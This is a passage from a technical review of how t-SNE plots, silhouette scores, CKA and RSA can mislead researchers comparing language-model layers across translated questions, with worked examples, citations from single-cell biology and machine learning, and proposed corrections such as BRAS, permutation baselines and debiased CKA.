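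t-SNE does often find meaningful groups in text. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, applied it to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had converted into vectors of 768 numbers. The map had many clusters that matched recognisable topics, such as individual countries. A plot of the first two principal components, which held less than 7% of the variance, showed little useful structure.

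### One plot, many silhouettes

All of this concerns what happens when the data are clustered, but a researcher starts with the plot and has to work out what the data are like. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that one cannot determine from the plot how strongly the data are clustered.

Their proof uses a simple property of the neighbour probabilities. Adding a constant C to every squared distance d² changes each exponential to

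exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

The factor exp(−C/2σ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so do the maps t-SNE can produce from them. In the rectangle, squared distances of 109, 116 and 125 give the same 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04 as before. Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every σᵢ scales by the same constant.

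Shrinking all the distances in a data set and then adding a constant to each can bring the data set arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, where all points are equally far apart, so its silhouette approaches 0. Bergam and colleagues conclude that for any data set with silhouette S, and any ε between 0 and 1, there is another data set with silhouette εS and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity.

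Their starkest case has two groups of equal size, 1 unit apart, with all the points in each group coinciding. Adding C to every squared distance gives the following values.

| C | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Silhouette of the data | Silhouette of the best map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.05 | 0.005 | 1 |

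The construction needs at most n − 1 dimensions for n points, so a layer's activations can take this form whenever the layer has at least as many coordinates as the researcher has inputs. The noisy version of the rectangle shows that a data set can come close to the construction without being contrived.

Bergam and colleagues also tried the construction on real data, a widely used set of 2,638 cells described by 50 numbers each. They shrank the differences between the cells' squared distances, added a constant, and computed a set of points with the resulting distances. The t-SNE plot of this "impostor" dataset was hard to tell from the plot of the original, although the clusters in the impostor data were far less separated.

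Reducing the data with principal component analysis (PCA) before running t-SNE, as many researchers do, breaks the exact equality. But in tests on 1,000 points from two normal distributions, Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar plots from data with very different silhouettes.

The clusters in a plot may still be real despite the theorem. Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so each cell in the impostor data has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, as in the original. If translations of a question sit together on a map, they may well be one another's nearest neighbours at that layer, even if they are only slightly closer to one another than to everything else. The plot suggests a hypothesis that the researcher can check by counting neighbours in the original space. This check is necessary because t-SNE can also produce clusters that are absent from the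 data, as *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes.

### Small changes, different plots

The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce from n points can come from two data sets whose corresponding distances differ by as little as one likes. In their example with 200 points at almost equal distances, changes of about 1% in the squared distances produced strikingly different maps. Li and Mossel prove that if the distances are exactly equal, the best map puts all the points in the same place.

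Bergam and colleagues designed these changes to produce particular pictures, and ordinary noise would rarely produce them. But a single added point can hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. They drew 400 points from two normal distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed them as two clear clusters. When they added one point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot barely changed.

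With unit variance in 2,000 dimensions, two random points are about 63 apart, but each is about 45 from the mean. The added point is therefore an extreme hub, the nearest neighbour of almost all the others, and takes up much of their neighbour probability. At a perplexity of 1, it takes up all of that probability. Bergam and colleagues give two data sets, one with a silhouette of 0 and one with 0.42, that t-SNE cannot distinguish at that setting once the point is added.

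They found a weaker version of the effect in text. For 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 points near the middle of the data could halve the map's silhouette score. A few generic prompts, with activations close to the average, might have the same effect on a map of prompts.

t-SNE also hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1). This ratio can be arbitrarily large in the data, but on a t-SNE map of many points it cannot exceed about 3.3, and in practice it rarely passed 0.2. This happens because t-SNE's averaging step gives every point a total probability of at least 1/(2n), however remote the point is. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced that step because an outlier's position on the map would otherwise be almost arbitrary. In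 a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, whereas PCA kept most of them apart.

### The dispute in single-cell biology

Biologists have argued about these plots for years because they use them to judge whether cells from different experiments or conditions group together. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on maps made by t-SNE and UMAP, a related method. They measured the difference between the two lists by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists share about 14 of the 30 cells.

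One of Chari and Pachter's tests closely resembles a comparison of layers. They merged two sets of pancreatic cells with each of two algorithms, and both algorithms mixed the sets to a similar extent in the original space. But the UMAP plots showed the sets well mixed after one algorithm and separate after the other, and they saw similar distortions with t-SNE. If the sets of cells were two languages and the algorithms were two layers, a researcher could wrongly conclude from such plots that one layer is much less sensitive to language than the other.

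Chari and Pachter also trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE did. They concluded that t-SNE and similar plots do more harm than good, even in exploratory work.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion, since t-SNE isn't designed to preserve distances. They predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The prediction was correct for more than 90% of cells on the t-SNE and UMAP maps, compared with less than 62% on the elephant. The t-SNE and UMAP maps preserved fewer than 40% of the original neighbours, but the new ones were usually of the same type. Most of the type labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favoured t-SNE,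 so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

The two results are compatible because a t-SNE map can be right about which kinds of points are neighbours and wrong about distances, mixing and individual neighbours. Lause and colleagues also found that silhouettes were much higher on the maps than in the original data. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide to clusters, but Bergam and colleagues' theorem shows that a map with a high silhouette can come from data with almost any positive silhouette. A silhouette computed from t-SNE coordinates therefore does not measure how well a layer separates meanings.

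### Comparing plots across layers

Researchers often present layers as a row of t-SNE plots, one per layer, with the points coloured by language in one version and by meaning in another. The LASA study also includes layer-by-layer plots. If the points form one cluster per language at layer 5 and one per question at layer 15, that is a reasonable hint that nearest neighbours tend to share a language at layer 5 and a meaning at layer 15.

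The clumps can look tighter at layer 15 than at layer 12 even when meaning accounts for less of the distance between activations at layer 15, because t-SNE sets its scales separately for each layer and ignores any constant added to the squared distances. De Bodt and colleagues also warn that distances between clusters on the map do not indicate distances in the data. Picking the layer with the cleanest plot is therefore not a valid way to find where meaning is most dominant.

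A better comparison uses the original activations, with the same inputs at every layer. The researcher can count how many of each activation's nearest neighbours share its meaning and how many share its language, correcting for hubs. De Bodt and colleagues likewise advise against running further analysis on two-dimensional maps or using them to support definitive claims.

Researchers who publish such plots should report at least the perplexity, the random seed, the initialisation and the sample of inputs. Perplexity matters especially for translated questions. If each question appears in three languages, only two other activations share a given activation's meaning. A perplexity of 30 then forces t-SNE to give weight to many unrelated questions, and the plot may show clusters by language where a lower value would show small groups of translations. Li and Mossel also prove that if the perplexity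 is n − 1 or more, the best map of n points is again a single spot, so small samples need low perplexity.

The seed and the initialisation determine which local minimum the algorithm reaches, so a pattern that appears from only one random start is weak evidence. The sample matters because a few central inputs can break up clusters. De Bodt and colleagues also list the software version and the range of settings tried, so readers can see whether the published plot is typical or the most attractive of many. Any PCA step and the number of components kept also belong in the report, because they change the distances t-SNE receives.

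## Tests of the silhouette score and its dependence on the sample

A silhouette computed from the original activations avoids the distortions of a t-SNE map, but it can still rank layers wrongly. The closest controlled test comes from single-cell biology, where researchers use silhouettes to check that cells group by type and not by laboratory batch. Yang and colleagues make the same comparison at each layer, with questions in place of cell types and languages in place of batches. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found that the scores often rank embeddings wrongly. One reason is that a silhouette depends heavily on which groups are in the sample, which is equally true when the groups are questions or languages.

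### Cell types and batches

Cells measured in different laboratories differ for technical reasons, so biologists use integration methods, which compute a new embedding meant to bring cells of the same type together whatever batch they came from. To compare these methods, they compute two scores from the silhouette s. For the cell type score, they group the cells by type and rescale s to (s + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1. For the batch score, they group the cells of each type by batch, average 1 − |s| over those cells, and then average over the types, so a silhouette of 0 counts as perfect mixing. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used silhouettes to judge how well a method had removed batch effects.

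They point out that biologists' use of the silhouette score departs from Rousseeuw's original use in two ways. First, the groups come from outside labels instead of a clustering algorithm. Labelled groups can be stretched or split into pieces, shapes that the silhouette handles badly. Second, biologists compare scores across embeddings. Choosing a layer by silhouette score shares both departures.

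Rautenstrauch and Ohler began with two-dimensional simulations. The silhouette score worked for its original use, choosing the number of clusters. When an algorithm split three true clusters into two, three and four groups, the scores were 0.72, 0.78 and 0.62, so the correct number scored highest. They then simulated three embeddings that separated two cell types equally well but differed in the shape and spacing of the clusters. The cell type scores nevertheless ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, or from 0.54 to 0.86 on the usual silhouette scale. The score also failed to distinguish three very different arrangements, one of them with strong batch effects, which all scored 0.65.

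Outside labels can help. *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering* (2024) compared two ways of training a network to cluster images. The less accurate method had the higher silhouette score when the researchers used the clusters each network had found, but the more accurate method scored higher when they used the true labels. Comparing scores across embeddings is harder to defend, because Wang and Ye proved that such comparisons can misrank groupings.

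### The nearest-cluster problem

The batch score also has a more specific flaw, which Rautenstrauch and Ohler call the nearest-cluster issue. The silhouette's b is a point's average distance to the members of the nearest other group, so groups further away don't affect it.

Suppose four batches of one cell type form two pairs. Batches 1 and 2 overlap, as do batches 3 and 4, but the two pairs are far apart. For a cell in batch 1, the average distance is about 1 to its own batch (a), about 1 to batch 2, the nearest other batch (b), and about 10 to batches 3 and 4. Because a and b are equal, s = 0 and the batch score is a perfect 1, although a large batch effect remains. In a simulation of this kind, the batch score was 0.98 with a strong batch effect, 0.96 with a mild one and 0.98 with none.

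Rautenstrauch and Ohler then compared embeddings of real cells. For each data set they had an embedding with no integration, at least one with weak integration and at least one with effective integration, so they knew how the embeddings should rank.

| Data | Cells | Batch score | Cell type score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, four donors at two sites | 24,704 | Wrong order | Almost the same for no and weak integration |
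| Bone marrow, full data set | 69,249 | Wrong order | Almost the same for no and weak integration |
| Lung atlas | 584,944 | Correct order, small differences | About the same for weak and effective integration |
| Breast atlas | 51,367 | Reversed order | Correct order |

The bone marrow data have the structure of the four-batch example, because cells from different sites differ more than cells from different donors at one site. In the breast atlas, the embedding with no integration had the best batch score. The cell type score did well there, probably because the cell types were well separated and the batch effects were small.

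The expected order for the real data depends on how Rautenstrauch and Ohler made or obtained the embeddings, and on their decision to treat differences between healthy donors as noise. They also simulated gene expression in cells with batch effects of known size, and again found the silhouettes unreliable. They tested whether a score can rank embeddings by how well cells mix and keep their types, so for language models their results bear on dominance but not on control.

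High scores do not guarantee a useful embedding. In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, Wang, Leskovec and Regev trained a small three-layer network that beat all the leading embedding methods on standard metrics but distorted the biological structure of the data.

### Repairs

Rautenstrauch and Ohler repaired the score mainly by defining b as the average distance to the cells in all other groups, not only the nearest. In the four-batch example, b becomes (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7 and s becomes (7 − 1)/7 = 0.86. The batch score falls from 1 to 0.14, which correctly indicates poor mixing. They also replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which separated good embeddings from bad ones more clearly. The resulting score, the batch-removal-adapted silhouette (BRAS), ranked all their real and simulated single-cell data correctly. So did CiLISI, a score based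 on how many batches appear among each cell's neighbours.

For cell types, they recommend giving up the silhouette in favour of measures such as the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The researcher first clusters the cells without looking at the labels, then checks for every pair of cells whether the clusters and the labels agree on putting the two together. The index is

ARI = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

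so it is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. At a layer of a language model, the researcher could cluster the activations and see whether the clusters match the questions or the languages better.

But the result depends on how the researcher chooses the clusters. Rautenstrauch and Ohler compared two ways of choosing them in *Metrics Matter*, the preprint of the study. One took the best ARI over all settings of the clustering algorithm, and the other considered only settings that gave roughly the true number of clusters. The two methods ranked the embeddings differently in several cases. For one embedding of the full bone marrow data, the best unrestricted score came from 12 clusters, although there were 22 cell types. The problem could be worse for translated questions, where the algorithm would have to find hundreds of clusters with only a few points each.

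Biologists have only partly adopted the repairs. *Stack*, a study of a model trained on single-cell data, uses BRAS for batches but still uses the ordinary silhouette score for cell types, alongside the ARI. *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* reports that metrics often rank integration methods differently, and proposes a new metric that combines distances with the mix of batches in each cell's neighbourhood.

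### Adding a third language

The rectangle from the first section shows how the nearest-cluster problem affects a comparison of meaning and language. The questions were 3 units apart, and English and Swahili were 4 apart. The silhouette score was 0 when the points were grouped by question and 0.33 when they were grouped by language. We can add the same two questions in Dutch, 1 unit from English on the side away from Swahili, so that Dutch is 5 units from Swahili.

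A bread question and a bicycle question are 3 apart in the same language, √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 apart between English and Dutch, 5 between English and Swahili, and √(3² + 5²) = 5.83 between Dutch and Swahili. By symmetry, the bicycle questions have the same scores as the bread questions, so scoring three activations is enough.

| Grouping | Activation | a | b | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | English bread | (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 | (3 + 5 + 3.16)/3 = 3.72 | 0.33 |
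| Question | Swahili bread | (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 | (5 + 3 + 5.83)/3 = 4.61 | 0.02 |
| Question | Dutch bread | (1 + 5)/2 = 3 | (3.16 + 5.83 + 3)/3 = 4.00 | 0.25 |
| Language | English bread | 3 | to Dutch: (1 + 3.16)/2 = 2.08 | −0.31 |
| Language | Swahili bread | 3 | to English: (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Language | Dutch bread | 3 | to English: (1 + 3.16)/2 = 2.08 | −0.31 |

The average silhouette score is now 0.20 by question and −0.09 by language. The difference between the two has risen from −0.33 to 0.29, so a layer that seemed to group by language now seems to group by meaning, although neither the network nor the four original activations have changed.

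Computing b as the average distance to all other groups, as in BRAS, raises the language silhouette from −0.09 to 0.23. The question silhouette stays at 0.20 because there is only one other question. The difference, question minus language, is then −0.03, which has the same sign as the original −0.33 but is much closer to zero.

Yang and colleagues compare this difference across layers, so the error matters only if its size varies from layer to layer. It can vary, because the spacing of languages can. Suppose that at a second layer the questions are again 3 apart, while English lies midway between Swahili and Dutch, 3 units from each. With English and Swahili alone, the difference is −0.33 at the first layer and 0 at the second, so the second layer ranks higher. Adding Dutch changes the differences to 0.29 and −0.08, which reverses the ranking.

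### Related languages, similar questions and group sizes

The effect of a new language depends on how close it is to the others. The following table compares the Dutch example with two other additions to the original rectangle.

| Sample | By question | By language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions in English and Swahili | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Add a language 1 unit from English | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.29 |
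| Add a language 4 units from English | −0.03 | 0.33 | −0.36 |
| Add a question 1 unit from the bread question | −0.24 | 0.43 | −0.67 |

Both new languages lie on the far side of English from Swahili, and the new question lies on the far side of the bread question from the bicycle question. Adding a closely related language makes the layer look more organised by meaning, while adding an unrelated one changes little. Adding a near-duplicate question, such as one about baking rolls, makes the layer look less organised by meaning, because it gives the bread question a very close neighbour in another group, which lowers b for the grouping by question. Prompts that all ask about weapons could therefore make meaning look weaker at a layer than prompts on varied topics would.

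The number of groups also affects b. Grouping the activations for Q questions in M languages by question gives Q small groups of M activations, while grouping them by language gives only M large groups of Q. The smallest of many noisy averages tends to be lower than the smallest of a few precise ones, so b tends to be lower for the question groups even if neither label affects the activations.

Suppose that distances vary randomly by 10% around their average, and that there are 100 questions in 10 languages. A point's average distance to a question group is taken over 10 distances, so it varies by about 3%. The smallest of 99 such averages is typically 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a silhouette of about −0.08. The average distance to a language group is taken over 100 distances, so it varies by only 1%. The smallest of nine such averages is typically 1.5 standard deviations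 below the mean, which gives a silhouette of about −0.015. The comparison is therefore slightly biased against clustering by meaning, and more so at layers where distances vary more.

Unequal cluster sizes can also distort the average silhouette score. Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, simulated four clusters of 100 points with an average silhouette of 0.623. Adding 5,000 points to a cluster far from the others raised the average by 41%, although the other clusters overlapped as much as before. Adding the points to a cluster close to others lowered the average. They recommend averaging within each cluster first and then across clusters, which kept the score stable in both cases. When the data set is too large to use in full, they also recommend drawing the same number of points from each cluster.

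If every question appears in every language, all groups of the same kind are the same size and the two averages are equal. The averages can differ when some translations are missing. A question that appears in only one language is a group of one, which has a silhouette of 0 by convention and so pulls the average towards 0.

Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering*, offer a way to judge whether a low score is low for the data at hand. For each point, they sort the other points by distance and try every way of cutting the list into a near part and a far part. The point's silhouette cannot exceed the largest value of

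1 − (average distance to the near part) / (average distance to the far part)

under any grouping, and averaging these limits over all points gives a ceiling for the data set. The ceiling is 0.33 for the original rectangle and 0.05 for the version with 5,000 noise coordinates. The grouping by language scores 0.33 and 0.05, so it is about as good as any grouping could be in both cases.

Reporting the ceiling at each layer would show when distance concentration has compressed the scores. The ceiling is less useful for comparing questions with languages, because many small groups may be unable to score near it. In Sträng and Dinh's five-point example, the best possible score was 0.75 with two groups, 0.52 with three and 0.31 with four.

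### Resampling questions and languages

Researchers can measure how much a result depends on the sample by recalculating it on resampled data. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) did this for RSA scores at each layer of several language models, drawing 1,000 samples of the stimuli with replacement and reporting the range that contained the middle 95% of the scores.

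Drawing questions with replacement does not suit silhouettes, because the same question can appear twice in a sample. If the two copies count as different questions, they form two groups in exactly the same place. With M languages, every point in those groups then has a silhouette of at most −1/M, regardless of the layer's geometry. If the copies count as one question, the zero distances between duplicate points make the group look tighter than it is.

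It is safer to draw subsets without replacement. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses subsets of 80% for some of its scores and multiplies their standard deviation by

√(m(n − 1) / (n(n − m)))

where n is the size of the full sample and m the size of the subset. For 80% subsets the factor is about 2. This corrects for the fact that large subsets overlap and therefore give similar results. For silhouettes the correction is approximate, since removing questions also removes possible nearest groups.

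Each subset should include all translations of every question it contains, and the researcher should use the same subsets at every layer. The researcher can then count how often each layer has the largest difference. If layer 15 does in nearly all subsets, the choice doesn't depend on a few questions. If the top layer varies between 12 and 18, the data are insufficient to rank these layers.

There are usually too few languages to draw random subsets, but the researcher can leave out one at a time. In the three-language example, the difference between the silhouettes is 0.29 with all three languages. It is −0.33 without Dutch, −0.56 without English and 0.98 without Swahili, so it reflects the choice of languages more than the layer.

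Yang and colleagues translated their questions again with Google Translate and with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, and found the same pattern across layers. They also found it in four other networks. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern comes from one translator or one network, but they do not test whether another set of questions or languages would lead to the same choice of layer.

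### Shuffled labels as a baseline

A silhouette of 0 is often a poor reference point, because meaningless labels can score well above or below it. A permutation test finds the right reference by recomputing the score after each of many random shuffles of the labels. If k of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

*A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) applied this test to clusters of student records. The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.318, and the average over 100 shuffles was −0.122. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) compared clusters of a language model's solutions with 200 random groupings that had the same cluster sizes. In both studies an algorithm had found the clusters in the data, so they would probably score higher than random labels even if the data had no real groups.

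A stricter baseline reruns the clustering algorithm on data without structure. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026), a study of knotted-cord records, shuffled each feature separately and repeated the whole clustering 1,000 times. The real clusters had a silhouette of 0.062, while those in the shuffled data averaged 0.259. On a two-dimensional UMAP map, the real clusters scored 0.817. Layer selection doesn't need this baseline if the labels are known questions and languages, because no algorithm has fitted them to the activations.

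The researcher must still decide which labels can be exchanged. The original rectangle has three possible groupings into pairs. Grouping by question scores 0, grouping by language scores 0.33, and pairing each English question with the wrong Swahili question scores −0.30. Among these three, the score by question is unremarkable. But if we shuffle the question labels only within each language, the language grouping can't occur, and the correct pairing scores 0.30 higher than the only alternative. Two questions are too few for a meaningful p-value, but ten questions in two languages allow 3.6 million pairings.

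Other papers also use restricted shuffles of this kind. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* exchanges labels only between words of equal length, so that word length cannot explain the result. *EuclidFM* (2026), which studies embeddings of astronomical images, shuffles labels among sources of similar brightness in the same part of the sky. It also shows that a shuffle with too few restrictions can mislead. Large sources had more neighbours with a certain quality flag, but a shuffle that kept the number of flags within each size group produced a similar pattern. Large sources tend to lie near one another and to have the flag more often, which is enough to explain the pattern.

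The baseline also has to be recomputed at every layer. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) ran the same shuffling procedure across the layers of several models, for a score based on angles between activations. The range of shuffled scores widened with depth in some models and narrowed in another. The range was wider where the activations had a lower effective dimension (rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.98). Silhouettes should behave similarly, because distances also vary more when the effective dimension is low.

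Finally, picking the best of 32 layers makes a high score more likely to occur by chance. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) accounts for this in a measure of the distance between group averages by shuffling the labels of whole tasks, recomputing the measure at every layer and keeping the highest value from each shuffle. The same method works for silhouettes. The researcher shuffles the question labels within each language, using the same shuffle at all layers, and compares the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Because the usual range of scores differs between layers, it is best to subtract the average of each layer's shuffled scores and divide by their standard deviation before taking the maximum.

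## Tests of CKA and RSA

CKA and RSA compare two sets of activations for matching inputs, whereas the silhouette scores a single set. If one set comes from English questions and the other from their Swahili translations, a high score suggests that the model represents both languages in a shared meaning space. But the score can also be high because there are too few questions, a handful of them are unusual, or surface features survive translation.

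### Looking for a shared space

To find such a layer, a researcher runs both versions of the questions through the model and keeps one activation per question at each layer, for example at the last token, because translations differ in their number of tokens. The researcher then compares the two sets with CKA or RSA and picks the layer with the highest score. The same method works for paraphrases or prompt styles. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), for instance, computes CKA at each layer between activations for the same questions in a "fast thinking" and a "slow thinking" mode, leaving out the instruction tokens.

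*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CKA as one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks. It became popular because it worked where earlier measures had failed. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) notes that Kornblith and colleagues could reliably match layers between training runs with CKA but not with several other measures. CKA also revealed relationships between layers of different architectures that the other measures missed.

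There is a further argument for CKA, which concerns linear decoding. Give each of the n inputs a random label of +1 or −1 and collect the labels in a vector z. If X holds the activations after subtracting the mean of each column, a simple linear decoder has weights Xᵀz, which point along the difference-of-means direction for those labels. Its outputs for the n inputs are XXᵀz. The average dot product between the outputs from X and those from Y is

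E[(XXᵀz)ᵀ(YYᵀz)] = ‖YᵀX‖²

which is the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the typical size of the two sets of outputs gives CKA itself. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) develops this idea for CKA and several related measures, which differ in how they penalise large decoder weights.

A high CKA between English and Swahili therefore means that decoders trained in the two languages tend to agree on the same questions. But this agreement is averaged equally over all possible labellings, almost all of which are meaningless, so the decoders may still disagree on the one distinction a researcher wants to steer, such as harmful against harmless. A high score also doesn't show that meaning dominates the layer's geometry, because CKA and RSA both ignore a constant offset between the languages.

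### High scores for unrelated activations

Ordinary CKA can be close to 1 for activations that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose X has n inputs and p coordinates, Y has n inputs and q coordinates, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the tables of dot products between inputs, after centring. Then

E[Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ] = (n − 1)pq

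E[Σ Kᵢⱼ²] = (n − 1)p(p + n)

E[Σ Lᵢⱼ²] = (n − 1)q(q + n)

Dividing the first by the square root of the product of the other two gives

CKA ≈ 1/√((1 + n/p)(1 + n/q)).

The bias comes from the diagonals of the tables. The dot product of an input with itself is about p, while the dot product of two different inputs is typically about √p in size. When p is much larger than n, the diagonal outweighs all the other entries combined, so any two such tables look alike. For two layers of width 4,096, the formula gives the following scores.

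| Number of inputs | Expected CKA of unrelated activations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance score is usually lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact expression for it. If a researcher repeatedly shuffles which Swahili question goes with which English one, the average CKA is

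√(D_X · D_Y)/(n − 1)

where D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the two sets, measured on the same n inputs. For 100 questions, the chance score is 0.02 if both effective dimensions are 2, 0.20 if they are 20, and 0.51 if they are 50. Since effective dimension changes from layer to layer, the chance score does too, and a peak in CKA may only mark the layer where activations spread over the most directions. Whitening makes this worse: with fewer inputs than coordinates, full whitening brings CKA to 1 for any two sets of activations.

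Murphy and colleagues showed how the bias can mislead a comparison of layers. They compared two image classifiers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of people viewing the same images. Ordinary CKA rose from the earlier to the later layers of both networks, as if later layers matched the brain better. It rose in much the same way after the researchers shuffled the recordings to break their match with the images. For MEG, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal.

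Their remedy is debiased CKA, which removes the diagonals. Let K̃ and L̃ be the tables of dot products with every diagonal entry set to 0, let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows, and let k and l be the sums of all their entries. The corrected numerator is

H(K, L) = [Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + kl/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σkᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

and debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). The two extra terms do the work of centring. On the brain data, this score was zero for the shuffled recordings. It was slightly positive for the real fMRI recordings and zero for MEG, so most of the apparent match had been an artefact.

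Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over shuffles, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))) regardless of the width or effective dimension. This standard deviation is 0.014 for n = 100 questions and 0.08 for n = 20. Some bias remains when the two sets are related, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a distance without the normalising denominator, which was more accurate when recordings were scarce. Its drawback for comparing layers is that it depends on the overall size of the activations, which can change with depth.

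RSA does not share this bias if it counts each pair of different inputs once. This excludes the diagonal, and the average correlation over shuffles is 0. But the entries aren't independent, because each of the n inputs appears in n − 1 pairs. A significance test therefore has to shuffle inputs rather than pairs.

### When a few inputs decide the score

More data and a corrected estimator do not make CKA robust to unusual inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the points in a data set all move by the same distance c in the same direction. They proved that, as c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered data approaches

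ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √D

where ρ is the share of points that stay put, m is the average of those points in the centred original data, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points there, and D is the effective dimension. After a large move, nearly all the variance in the altered data lies along one direction, which records only which points moved.

In one test, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Every point kept its position relative to the rest of its own cube, and the cubes remained separate, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of 0.11. They then took 10,000 activations from the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved one class of images without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify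 both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving only one image also lowered CKA sharply, but the image had to move much further.

Shifts of this kind could plausibly occur between languages. For example, a model might react strongly to five questions about weapons in English but not in Swahili. An offset shared by all the Swahili questions does not change CKA, but an offset to only some of them does. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the activations have an effective dimension of 20 in each language, and the five weapons questions move together in a new direction by three times the typical distance between questions.

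| Activations for the 100 questions | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement in both languages | 1 | 1 |
| Same, but five questions move in one language | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated arrangements | 0.20 | 0 |
| Unrelated, but the same five move in both languages | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the last row, a score of about 0.95 reflects only that the same five questions are set apart from the rest in both languages. A researcher choosing a layer for safety training might care about that distinction, but the score doesn't show whether the other 95 questions are arranged similarly in the two languages.

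In large image networks, CKA maps, which show the score for every pair of layers, often contain a block of consecutive layers that all look nearly identical. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this naturally occurring block to a small number of dominant images with similar characteristics. They also used synthetic images to show that simple image statistics dominate the geometry of the layers in the block. These layers share their first principal component, but that component differs greatly between networks trained from different random seeds.

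Anyone reporting a CKA peak should therefore recompute it leaving out one question at a time, and then one topic at a time, to see whether the peak depends on a few of them. As the table shows, the debiased estimator protects somewhat against a single outlier but very little against a group of questions that move together.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, but a network's behaviour may depend on other directions. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which Ding, Denain and Steinhardt removed low-variance principal components from a network's activations. Probing accuracy fell significantly, but CKA hardly changed. *Geometric Stability* (2026) added noise to low-variance directions instead. CKA stayed above 0.99 at a noise scale of 0.05 and fell below 0.95 at 0.20, while a comparison of distance tables, as in RSA,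 fell below 0.95 at 0.10. Both measures approached 0 at scales of 1 or more, so they do respond to these directions when the noise is large.

CKA can also stay high when behaviour changes. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) edited the weights of a robot-control model to suppress one skill and compared the edited model's activations with the original's. CKA was between 0.84 and 0.93 at every depth. The study takes this as a sign that the edit masked the skill without erasing it, but treats the evidence as only suggestive, partly because it did not compute a baseline with shuffled pairs.

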